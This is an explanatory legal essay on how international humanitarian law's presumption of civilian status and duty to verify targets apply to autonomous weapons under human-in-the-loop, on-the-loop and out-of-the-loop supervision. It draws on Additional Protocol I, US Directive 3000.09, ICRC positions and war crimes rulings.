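# The presumption of civilian status and human supervision of autonomous weapons

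## The rules of attack and the ways a human can be involved

International humanitarian law, which military lawyers often call the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. It forbids attacks on civilians, and it requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. States wrote these rules for soldiers and commanders, who could hesitate and hold their fire. An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets on its own once someone has switched it on. Governments, lawyers and the Red Cross disagree about what the rules then require of the people involved, including whether a human must approve each strike or only be able to stop one. Some lawyers doubt that the law requires either.

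### The law and whom it binds

Most of the written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It applies mainly to wars between states and binds the more than 170 states that have joined it. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined.

Customary international law fills much of that gap. Its rules come from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. Custom binds every state, whatever treaties it has signed, and much of it also binds both sides in a civil war. Nobody enacts custom, so lawyers have to infer it, and they disagree about the results. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, judged in *Out of the Loop* that most of the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities reflect custom and so bind the United States too. States have argued over whether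 the rule on doubt is an exception.

The Protocol divides people mainly into combatants and civilians. Combatants are the members of a warring party's armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains, and the enemy may attack them unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Military medics and chaplains are not civilians either, but have their own legal protection. Civilians are, broadly, people who do not belong to the armed forces, and they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, for instance by shooting at soldiers. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A warship qualifies by its nature, while a school qualifies by its use if troops fire from its windows and normally stops qualifying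 once they have left.

Three rules govern attacks. Distinction means that parties may direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives and civilians who are directly participating in hostilities. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions, in Article 57 of the Protocol, requires parties to take care to spare civilians when planning, deciding on and carrying out an attack. This includes verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

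Under Article 49, any act of violence against the adversary is an attack, whether offensive or defensive, so a crew that shoots down a missile is legally attacking. With autonomous weapons, it is less clear whether the attack begins when someone activates the weapon or when the weapon finds a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote this law, takes the first view in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (March 2026). It holds that each engagement of a specific person or object is a separate attack that starts at activation. The ICRC reasons that humans must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation, because afterwards the weapon needs no human. In support, it cites a treaty on mines, under which several duties take effect when soldiers lay the mine.

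The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ. Its reasoning also fits an unattended weapon better than a supervised one, since a supervisor can still make some assessments after activation. But if the ICRC is right, the person who activates the weapon must first have judged every strike it might make throughout the area and time in which it is active.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors register heat, movement, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it applies force when the readings fit a target profile, which is a stored description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and a landmine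 meets it. The definition excludes software that only advises a commander and missiles that only steer themselves to a target a person has already chosen.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view because the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all hold some version of it. They object that it is too broad, since it includes missile interceptors and radar-seeking missiles that armed forces have owned for decades. Government experts at the UN talks recently agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which Lundgren and Wood also consider far too broad. Narrow definitions have problems too. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The standard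 view seems more useful for questions about supervision, because it classifies weapons by what people have to do rather than by how intelligent the machine is.

The usual labels for the human's role refer to a loop, a repeating cycle of decision. Military writers commonly divide the cycle into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that one way to measure a machine's autonomy is by how much it depends on people during these steps.

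Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to argue for a ban, distinguished three kinds of weapon by how a human is involved. A human-in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon delivers force with no human input or interaction. The report helped spread these labels in the legal debate, and within months Schmitt and Thurnher were citing them to argue against the ban. The labels were older than the report, which described the division as already in frequent use, and a 2003 US Joint Forces Command study had "Taking the Human Out of the Loop" in its title.

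The US military defines its own terms in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has been in force since January 2023, and three of its definitions matter here.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2012 text said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been deleted. The deletion changes little, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. In American usage, therefore, a weapon still counts as autonomous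 if a supervisor can veto its engagements. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) matched the on-the-loop label to the Directive's supervised category, and Schmitt and Thurnher matched the in-the-loop label to its semi-autonomous category. The arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the human does nothing.

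| Arrangement | If the human does nothing | Closest US term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | No strike | Semi-autonomous | A missile that homes on a target the pilot picked |
| Human-on-the-loop | The strike goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous | The Patriot air-defence system |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The strike goes ahead, and nobody is in a position to stop it | Autonomous | A drone that finds and hits its own target without a radio link |

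The pairing in the first row is only approximate, because a semi-autonomous weapon may choose when to fire as long as an operator chose the target. The operator therefore approves the target, and may do so some time before the strike.

Under US policy, human supervision can also exempt a weapon from senior review. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vessels or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles can skip that review. For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption is for "time-critical or saturation attacks", when the operator has the least time to supervise.

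These definitions may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defense secretary to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary with concerns about any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December.

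### One engagement, step by step

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on warships as a last defence against incoming missiles. It belongs to a class called close-in weapon systems, or CIWS, which sailors pronounce "Sea Whiz". According to Schmitt and Thurnher, a crew can program it to detect and engage inbound missiles automatically, on parameters that include speed and altitude. In automatic operation an engagement goes roughly like this:

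1. Engineers and crew set the target profile: how fast and how high an object must be flying, among other things, for the gun to treat it as a missile.
2. The crew activates the gun. From this moment it can fire without any further human act.
3. The radar detects an object and follows it.
4. The gun's computer compares the object's track with the profile and finds a match.
5. The gun fires.

Under a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the gun waits for human approval between the fourth step and the fifth, after it has found a match. Under a human-on-the-loop arrangement, it does not pause there. The supervisor can switch the gun off at any time after activation, but can veto a particular target only once the radar has picked it up, and a veto is of little use after the rounds have hit. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. In that time the supervisor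 would have to notice the match, conclude that it is wrong and act.

If a weapon needs a sailor's approval to fire, hesitating puts the ship at risk, but if it fires unless the sailor vetoes it, hesitating endangers whatever the computer has mistaken for a missile.

People carry out the first two steps under every arrangement, including the out-of-the-loop one. Schmitt and Thurnher write that a fully autonomous system is "never entirely human-free" because somebody has to program it and somebody has to decide to use it in a given place.

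### Why the labels blur

A supervisor who has no time to act is on the loop in name only. Human Rights Watch allowed for this in 2012 by including in its term "fully autonomous weapon" any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision was so limited that it was in effect out of the loop.

Sources disagree on whether the Phalanx is an on-the-loop or out-of-the-loop weapon. The ICRC lists close-in weapon systems, which include the Phalanx, among the defensive weapons that humans supervise and can interrupt. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket interceptor as out-of-the-loop weapons that permit human control, because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. It concludes that the difference between on and out of the loop is generally one of degree. (It also uses "semi-autonomous" for on-the-loop weapons,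 whereas the Pentagon uses the term for something closer to in-the-loop ones.) The ICRC's classification records that a means of stopping the gun exists, which can be settled from a weapon's specifications, while the encyclopedia's depends on whether anyone could use it in time, which cannot.

The same weapon can also be used under different arrangements. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* (Noah Tan, Just Security, July 2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, and they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Yet according to Anduril's chief executive in 2023, the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, so the operating procedure requires more human control than the hardware does. The Pentagon classes a weapon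 with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous for the purposes of review, but a weapon that the military intends to use only in semi-autonomous mode does not need the senior review.

An enemy can also end human supervision of a distant drone by jamming its radio link. The drone then aborts or carries on, depending on how it was designed. According to a 2021 UN report, forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its maker disputes this and says that a human operator performs its strikes.

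The boundary of the in-the-loop category is also unclear. Tan imagines a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm hunts them down one at a time, it is doubtful that a human selected those targets in the Directive's sense. Even a human who approves every strike may add very little. In a statement to the UN talks that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, the US delegation said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgment, if any.

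### How militaries use these weapons now

The ICRC describes the current use of autonomous weapons as fairly cautious. Almost all of those now in use have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Militaries typically aim them at missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Most are used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, or where barriers or similar measures keep civilians out, and many are fixed in place. The ICRC makes an exception for mines, which armed forces have used much more freely, with terrible results for civilians.

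It is hard to say how far to rely on the ICRC's "almost all". The ICRC gives no count of weapons, and it cites a working paper from February 2015 for its remark about supervised defensive systems. Tan points to the V2U, a Russian attack drone from February 2025 that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can reportedly find and strike targets without an operator. That description comes from Russia's enemy in the war, but it would still be unwise to treat the ICRC's summary as a description of the front line in Ukraine. Tan reads the Directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

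The ICRC expects militaries to become less cautious. It sees them bringing artificial intelligence into targeting, developing swarms, buying loitering munitions for offensive use and widening their range of targets. The present restraint keeps questions of legal status simple, because an enemy missile in flight is a military objective by nature and will still be one when the gun fires. But a truck or a building may change from a military objective to a civilian object within hours, and a person's status can change between the weapon's activation and the strike.

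## The presumption that a person or object is civilian in case of doubt

An attacker often cannot tell whether a person, a house or a truck is a lawful target. Additional Protocol I addresses this uncertainty in one sentence about people and another about objects, and lawyers still disagree about how much those sentences require.

Article 50(1) tells attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt" about that person's status. Article 52(3) covers objects, but only those "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as places of worship, dwellings and schools. If an attacker is unsure whether the enemy is using such an object in a way that contributes effectively to military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

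### Gaps in the text

The rule for objects, Article 52(3), is much narrower than the rule for people. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a post on the blog Articles of War, West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts (2023) point out that it does not cover objects that are not normally used for civilian purposes alone, such as means of transport and communication facilities. It also applies only to doubt about how the enemy is using an object now, not to doubt about whether the object's location or intended later use makes it a military objective. For example, it does not cover an attacker's suspicion that enemy troops will move into a school next week.

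A truck that may be carrying either shells or flour therefore probably falls outside the text of Article 52(3). *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) calls it "self-evident" that doubt can bar attacks on other objects too. That seems right, because the general ban on attacking civilian objects protects a flour truck whether or not Article 52(3) does, and nobody may bomb it on a guess. But the treaty has no rule for what an attacker should presume when the evidence about a truck is mixed.

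The *San Remo Manual on International Law*, a 1994 expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, has a separate rule for vessels and aircraft that are exempt from attack, such as hospital ships. Attackers must presume that such a vessel or aircraft is not contributing to military action. They may act against it if they can establish on a balance of probabilities that it is.

Delegates to the conference that drafted the Protocol disagreed even about the narrow rule for objects. Some wanted an exception for the "contact zone", where the opposing forces meet. The US delegation warned that no one could expect a soldier risking his life to give objects, as distinct from people, the benefit of the doubt. The conference did not adopt the exception. The presumption applies only in case of doubt, and an early commentary by Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who had taken part in the conference, suggested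 that the problem would seldom arise, because soldiers under fire from a line of buildings are unlikely to doubt that the enemy is using them.

### Doubt about what a civilian is doing

Article 50(1) addresses doubt about whether a person is a civilian, but soldiers are often unsure about what the person is doing. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, possibly to bury a bomb. Burying a bomb is direct participation in hostilities and clearing a drain is not, but the two may look identical from the air.

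The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which does not bind states, extended the presumption to cases where it is unclear whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities or whether a person has joined an armed group. The ICRC argues that protection is the general rule for civilians and direct participation the exception, so people keep their protection until the facts meet the conditions of the exception. Under the guidance, soldiers may still use force against a civilian who gravely threatens public security without clearly taking part in hostilities, but only under the standards of policing and self-defence.

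Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *"Embodied AI" and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, reject this extension. Their main subject is whether a civilian robot could take part in hostilities, and they worry that the ICRC's approach would sometimes give a robot more legal protection than a human soldier. But the argument they adopt is about people, and it comes from Schmitt and William Boothby, who both attended the expert meetings that preceded the ICRC's guidance. They argue that soldiers who ask whether a civilian is participating have already settled that he is a civilian, so the presumption in Article 50(1) does not apply to his participation, which is a question of fact like any other.

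Schmitt goes further and argues that soldiers should treat grey areas as participation in the fighting, because this gives civilians a reason to keep away from it. Israel's Supreme Court reasoned in the same way in its 2006 Targeted Killings judgment, although it also held that troops may not attack a participating civilian if they can use a less harmful means, such as arrest.

This is a plausible reading of Article 50(1), since the sentence mentions only civilian status. The argument about incentives is weaker. A farmer whose field lies beside the road cannot farm it from somewhere else, and he may not know that his digging looks suspicious to a drone crew. Grimal and Pollard concede that civilians cannot always leave such situations. The experts at the ICRC's meetings never endorsed the guidance as a whole, but the ICRC reports that they agreed to presume protection when a civilian's status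 as a target was in doubt. Schmitt and Boothby nevertheless later wrote against this presumption.

### What kind of presumption it is

Courts and tribunals use presumptions to decide who has to prove what. Under Article 45 of the Protocol, for example, a captured fighter who claims to be a prisoner of war is presumed to be one until a competent tribunal has ruled. The rule on doubt gives a default to soldiers who must decide without a tribunal. If a soldier is unsure whether a man beside a road is a civilian, the default is to hold fire.

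The drafters' choice of words reflects this difference, though lawyers read it in different ways. An earlier draft of Article 50(1) used "presumed", which the conference changed to "considered" to avoid confusion with the rule on prisoners. Nasu and Watts infer that the drafters wanted less legalistic wording that an ordinary soldier could follow. Bothe, Partsch and Solf thought the change did not affect the meaning. In their view, the rule in practice requires attackers to act honestly on the information they have, not on speculation.

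The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the rule in a criminal case, where it works differently than on the battlefield. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo for almost two years of the siege, while his troops shelled and sniped at the city's residents. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial judges held that an attacker must not target a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. Clothing, activity, age and sex may count as evidence of the person's status.

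At trial, however, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person in those circumstances could not have believed the victim to be a combatant. The presumption does not shift the burden of proof to the accused. The judges also held that the crime of attacking civilians requires intent or recklessness. A soldier who negligently mistakes a farmer for a fighter has broken the rule on doubt but has not committed that crime.

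### How much doubt is enough

Neither article sets a threshold of doubt. Read literally, they forbid an attack if any doubt remains, but Schmitt and Schauss argue that this reading would contradict state practice since the principle of distinction began. The drafters rejected two more precise proposals. Australia proposed presuming civilian status until it was "otherwise established", and Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption last until an attacker had reasonable grounds to think that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

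States interpret the rule differently. Britain declared on ratifying the Protocol that the rule applies only in cases of "substantial doubt", after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation, and France made a similar reservation. Under the Australian and Danish manuals, a person whose status is in doubt is treated as a civilian. Under Norway's manual, the commander weighs the remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The American standard is a good-faith decision based on the information available at the time.

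The rules of engagement for American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate. Governments often set such rules more strictly than the law requires, and Schmitt and Schauss deny that this rule is evidence of a legal threshold. The ICRC has not named a threshold either. In its 2009 guidance, it asks for "the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". That level depends on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to civilians.

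The case of the man digging beside the road shows how much these standards differ. Suppose it is night, insurgents have buried bombs in the area before, and soldiers watching him through a drone's infrared camera reasonably estimate a 60 per cent chance that he is planting one. In one version, the road is closed until morning and the soldiers can keep watching him. In the other, a convoy that nobody can reach by radio will pass in five minutes. Only "balance of probabilities" translates easily into a percentage, so most of the answers below are rough.

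| Standard | Road closed until morning | Convoy five minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt at all (literal reading of the Protocol) | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Reasonable certainty (US rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq) | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Balance of probabilities (borrowed from naval warfare) | May fire | May fire |
| No substantial doubt (Britain) | Hold fire | Probably may fire |
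| Doubt weighed against the cost of not attacking (Norway) | Hold fire | Probably may fire |
| Good faith on the available information (United States) | Depends on the commander | Probably may fire |

While the road is closed, most of the standards lead to the same answer because waiting does almost no harm. Article 57 would in any case require the soldiers to do everything feasible to verify the target first. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes this duty as customary law too. With the convoy, the standards give different answers. Under the British and Norwegian standards, the man with the spade has less protection because other people are in danger. A fixed threshold would protect him equally in both versions, but the people in the convoy would suffer the harm if he were planting a bomb. The good-faith standard is the hardest for an outsider to apply, since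 two honest commanders could look at the same pictures and decide differently.

### Certainty and the value of the target

Schmitt and Schauss think that the required certainty should vary in this way, and they try to state the relationship in general terms. The more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They write the condition for a lawful attack as an inequality:

value of the effect sought × probability of achieving it > weight of unintended civilian harm × probability of that harm

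The probability of achieving the effect is the product of three terms: the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the probability that the strike kills him, and the strength of the connection between his death and the effect the attacker wants. That connection may be weak if an insurgent group can replace a dead commander within days. The probability of unintended harm is the probability of a wrong identification times the probability that the strike kills.

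A strike is about as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter, so for attacks on people that term cancels out. Let *p* be the probability of a correct identification, *E* the value of the effect, *N* the strength of the connection, and *H* the weight of killing a civilian by mistake. The condition becomes:

*p* × *E* × *N* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically and decline to fix a threshold, but their reasoning can be illustrated with cases in which the death is certain to produce the effect, so that *N* is 1. If the effect is worth as much as the civilian life at risk, the attacker must be more than 50 per cent sure of the identification. For a low-ranking fighter whose death is worth a quarter as much, the figure rises to 80 per cent. For a senior commander whose death is worth four times as much, it falls to 20 per cent. On this reasoning,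 soldiers could lawfully shoot a man who was almost four times as likely to be a civilian as to be the commander.

That result is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires attackers to treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt. Schmitt and Schauss accept that nobody may attack on mere speculation, but a 20 per cent chance based on solid intelligence is not speculation. They also draw their analogy from proportionality, which applies only to strikes on lawful targets. The ban on targeting civilians contains no balancing test, and the ICTY judges in Galić refused to read an exception for military necessity into it. Schmitt and Schauss could reply that they let necessity count only while the attacker does not know whether the target is a civilian, but the drafters wrote Article 50(1) for that situation.

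The law professor Adil Haque also lets the required certainty vary, but he sets a minimum. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his work, an attacker must always have at least a reasonable belief that the target is lawful. The evidence that the target is lawful must clearly outweigh the evidence that it is not, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises steeply as the target's military value falls. Reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader if the attacker cannot wait for better information, whereas attacking a member of the group who only does minor administrative work might require near-certainty.

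Haque's minimum threshold rules out the strike on the commander at 20 per cent certainty. It may also protect the man beside the road, even with the convoy approaching, because evidence that leaves the soldiers 60 per cent certain does not clearly outweigh the alternative. Haque defends the asymmetry on moral grounds, arguing that mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill somebody. Schmitt and Schauss object that this imports ideas from outside the law. Their own method has a similar problem, though, since someone has to decide how much a civilian's life weighs against a military advantage, and the law does not set that value.

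Geoffrey Corn, another law professor, would replace the sliding scale with tiers modelled on US search-and-seizure law. Attacking enemy soldiers and equipment would require only reasonable suspicion, attacking objects normally in civilian use would require probable cause, and attacking civilians who may be taking a direct part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence. Under this last standard, the soldiers could shoot the digging man if they were 60 per cent certain he was taking part, whether or not a convoy was coming.

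There is also a practical argument for a firmer rule. Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan (2025) call the rule vital in their Articles of War post *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt*, and point out that people caught in a city at war often can neither leave nor stay indoors until the war ends. Some of them carry guns or run when they see soldiers. If armies apply the presumption so narrowly that people lose protection for such ordinary behaviour, civilian status stops meaning anything.

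Radončić and Stanley-Ryan also argue that a government that loosens its gun laws in wartime, or calls on citizens to join in patriotic hacking, cannot expect the enemy to presume that everyone is a civilian in case of doubt. They accept that the law does not require absolute certainty, but they do not propose a threshold of their own. Their argument is therefore more useful for understanding the harm a weak presumption causes than for deciding what the soldiers by the road should do.

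### The Pentagon's change of position

The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, first published in 2015, denied that customary law contained this presumption, stating that "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". It still barred commanders from attacking civilians on the basis of "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about whether they might be lawful targets, but it let commanders act on the available information in doubtful cases.

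The department's two main reasons were that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and that it would reward enemies who hide among civilians. Nasu and Watts see the influence of W. Hays Parks, a combat veteran and Pentagon lawyer who contributed to drafts of the manual. Parks had complained that the Protocol's presumption shifted the burden entirely onto the attacking force.

In July 2023 the department reversed its position. Under the revised manual, commanders and other decision-makers "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. According to a footnote, the presumption does not apply the evidence rules of legal proceedings to combat.

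Nasu and Watts criticised the change immediately, mainly for using the word "presumption". They read Article 50(1) as requiring an attacker to treat a person as civilian only once mixed evidence has created some doubt. The revised manual contains no such condition. They fear that soldiers must now start by presuming that everyone and everything around them is civilian, and may attack only after disproving it. If so, the United States has taken on a broader duty than the states that joined the Protocol.

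They also object that the department made the presumption part of the principle of distinction, which in their view will make it easier to accuse American troops of unlawful killing. They add that the revision leaves open whether soldiers can aim a weapon or measure the range to a target before they have overcome the presumption, and whether a headquarters can overcome it for them. Nasu and Watts would have preferred to drop the word "presumption" and ask only whether the attacker has reasonable grounds to believe, or believes in good faith, that the target is a military objective.

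The practical change may be smaller than they suggest. The presumption no longer applies once the available information "indicates" a military objective, and the passage does not specify how strongly. The commander then decides in good faith, as under the old manual. Under either version, soldiers who know only that a man is standing beside a road could not lawfully attack him, because they would be acting on speculation. Once he starts to dig, a commander has to judge under either version whether the digging is enough. The revision clearly changes the starting point, which is now protection. In February 2025 Radončić and Stanley-Ryan were still citing this wording as the American position.

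### Whether the rule is customary law

The American reversal matters to other countries because it could affect customary law, the only possible source of a general rule on doubt for states outside the Protocol. (The United States has accepted a narrower rule about objects in a treaty on mines and booby traps.) Customary law also matters in civil wars, where insurgents bury many of their roadside bombs, because the treaty rules for those wars do not include the presumption.

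Nasu and Watts take the revised manual to mean that the Pentagon now regards the presumption as customary law. They themselves consider the question unsettled and hard to resolve, because armies rarely disclose how they choose their targets, even to allies. When a party to the Protocol does presume, in a case of doubt, that someone is a civilian, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether it is following the treaty or customary law.

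The ICRC's large 2005 study of customary law contains no separate rule on doubt. In the commentary, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, the ICRC called for a careful assessment of whether there are enough indications to justify an attack, and added that "one cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious". It thought the same approach seemed justified in civil wars.

Expert groups have found more support for the rule on people than for the rule on objects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on the law of cyber operations, treats the presumption for people as customary, but its experts could not agree about objects. They did not settle how much doubt triggers the presumption for people, and Radončić and Stanley-Ryan report that some thought it might not extend to doubt about a person's conduct. A similar manual on air and missile warfare keeps the presumption for people but requires only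 reasonable grounds before an attack on a normally civilian object. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, by contrast, includes a presumption for objects but none for people. The United States entered several reservations to that doctrine but none to the presumption for objects, even though its own manual denied at the time that any such presumption existed.

Schmitt and Schauss think the Pentagon was wrong to deny that the two articles are customary law. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan believe that most lawyers now accept some kind of customary rule but disagree about its scope. If they are right, soldiers of a state outside the Protocol may not shoot the man beside the road merely because he looks suspicious, even in a civil war, although customary law does not specify how much more than suspicion they need.

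## The duty to verify a target and when it is discharged

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, the people who plan an attack or decide on one must take every feasible step to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. They must also check that it has no special protection, as a hospital does, and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids the attack. (The article does not mention civilians who are directly participating in hostilities, whom soldiers may attack.) Soldiers who choose the target themselves can finish these checks just before they fire, but when a weapon chooses the target, lawyers disagree about whether the user can finish them before activating the weapon and, if not, who or what does the rest.

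### An effort that continues until the strike

At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. States now mostly read the article more broadly. According to Britain's military manual, responsibility can fall on anyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, provided they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. By that test, the duty binds the person who activates an autonomous weapon and anyone whose approval the weapon needs before it strikes.

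The article requires attackers to make an effort to verify their targets, but not to guarantee the result. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, traces this to the drafting. One version would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives. Britain objected that this was an unrealistic, absolute obligation, and Belgium argued that the duty to take precautions could only be a duty to use the right means. The delegates settled on "everything feasible", which means whatever is practicable in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A commander may therefore take into account the danger to a patrol that goes for a closer look, or another unit's need for the same surveillance drone.

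An army meets its duty to verify a target if it makes every feasible check before attacking, even if it still bombs a farmhouse by mistake. Bombing the farmhouse on a guess breaches the duty, even if the house turns out to be full of enemy soldiers. The effort also has to start well before any particular attack. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets.

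Verification must also stay current. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere, and it tells commanders to keep reviewing their target lists. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, inclusion on an approved list is not enough to verify a target. The Norwegian manual requires troops who lose sight of a person they plan to attack to identify him again. If new facts show during the attack that the target is unlawful, the attacker has a separate duty to cancel or suspend the attack.

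### Why a category is not a target

Sari argues that Article 57 requires attackers to verify particular people and things, because it refers to "the objectives to be attacked". On this reading, an army that has decided in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives must still verify that the long vehicle on a drone's camera is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. National manuals support this reading. The American manual requires attackers to confirm that they have found the intended target, and the Norwegian manual requires them to locate "the right person" in a planned attack on a person.

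War crimes judges have also insisted on evidence about the particular target. In *Strugar* (2005), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried a Yugoslav army general over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. By Sari's account, the judges looked for any credible intelligence to justify classing the specific target as military, and found none. Dragomir Milošević, Galić's successor as the Bosnian Serb commander around Sarajevo, tried to defend attacks by pointing to the character of the zones where they took place. The tribunal's appeal judges rejected that defence in 2009.

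The judges in *Karadžić* (2019), the appeal of the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, similarly asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was being used for military action.

These cases were criminal trials, not rulings on Article 57, and people had chosen all the targets. They are good authority that general suspicion about an area does not make a particular house in it a lawful target. They are weaker authority on when to verify a target, because none of them involved checking a house that a machine would pick later.

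### The four parts of verification

Sari breaks verification down into four tasks. For a strike on a rocket launcher they would look like this:

1. **Gathering information.** Analysts collect satellite images, intercepted messages and reports about a vehicle and its surroundings.
2. **Assessing its reliability.** They ask how old the images are, whether the reports are independent of each other and whether the enemy may have planted a decoy.
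3. **Characterising the target in law.** Someone concludes that the vehicle described in the file is a military objective and that no rule forbids attacking it.
4. **Confirming the specific target.** Immediately before the strike, someone checks that the vehicle in the sights is the vehicle in the file. Sari calls this individuation.

Article 57 expressly mentions only the legal conclusion. Sari infers the other tasks from the meaning of "verify", the drafting history and military practice. The inference seems sound, because a legal conclusion about a vehicle is no use if it rests on an inaccurate report or if the crew then bombs a different vehicle.

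In a planned NATO strike, headquarters staff and the crew share the work of verifying the target. Headquarters staff build a file, test the intelligence behind it and decide whether the target is lawful. They may do this days or weeks ahead, and they are judging a description of the target. At the end, the crew matches that description to a real vehicle through what NATO calls positive identification. When an unexpected target appears, a single team may have to do all of this quickly. In both cases, the duty is complete only once somebody has identified the actual object to be struck.

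If a pilot picks out a vehicle and fires a missile that homes on it, people can complete all four tasks before launch. But a commander who sends a weapon to look for launchers does not yet know at activation which vehicle it will hit.

### The dispute over activation

The ICRC treats each attack as beginning when the weapon is activated, because it holds that only humans may determine whether a strike is lawful, and an active weapon selects its targets without a human. In the ICRC's view, machines may still carry out technical tasks.

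The user must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, including those triggered by the wrong vehicle. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if the user should expect civilian vehicles to set it off too. A target profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over would carry a high risk of matching the trucks of fleeing civilians. The sonar signature of an enemy submarine is much less likely to match a merchant ship. For this reason, the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and to limit how long and how widely the weapons operate.

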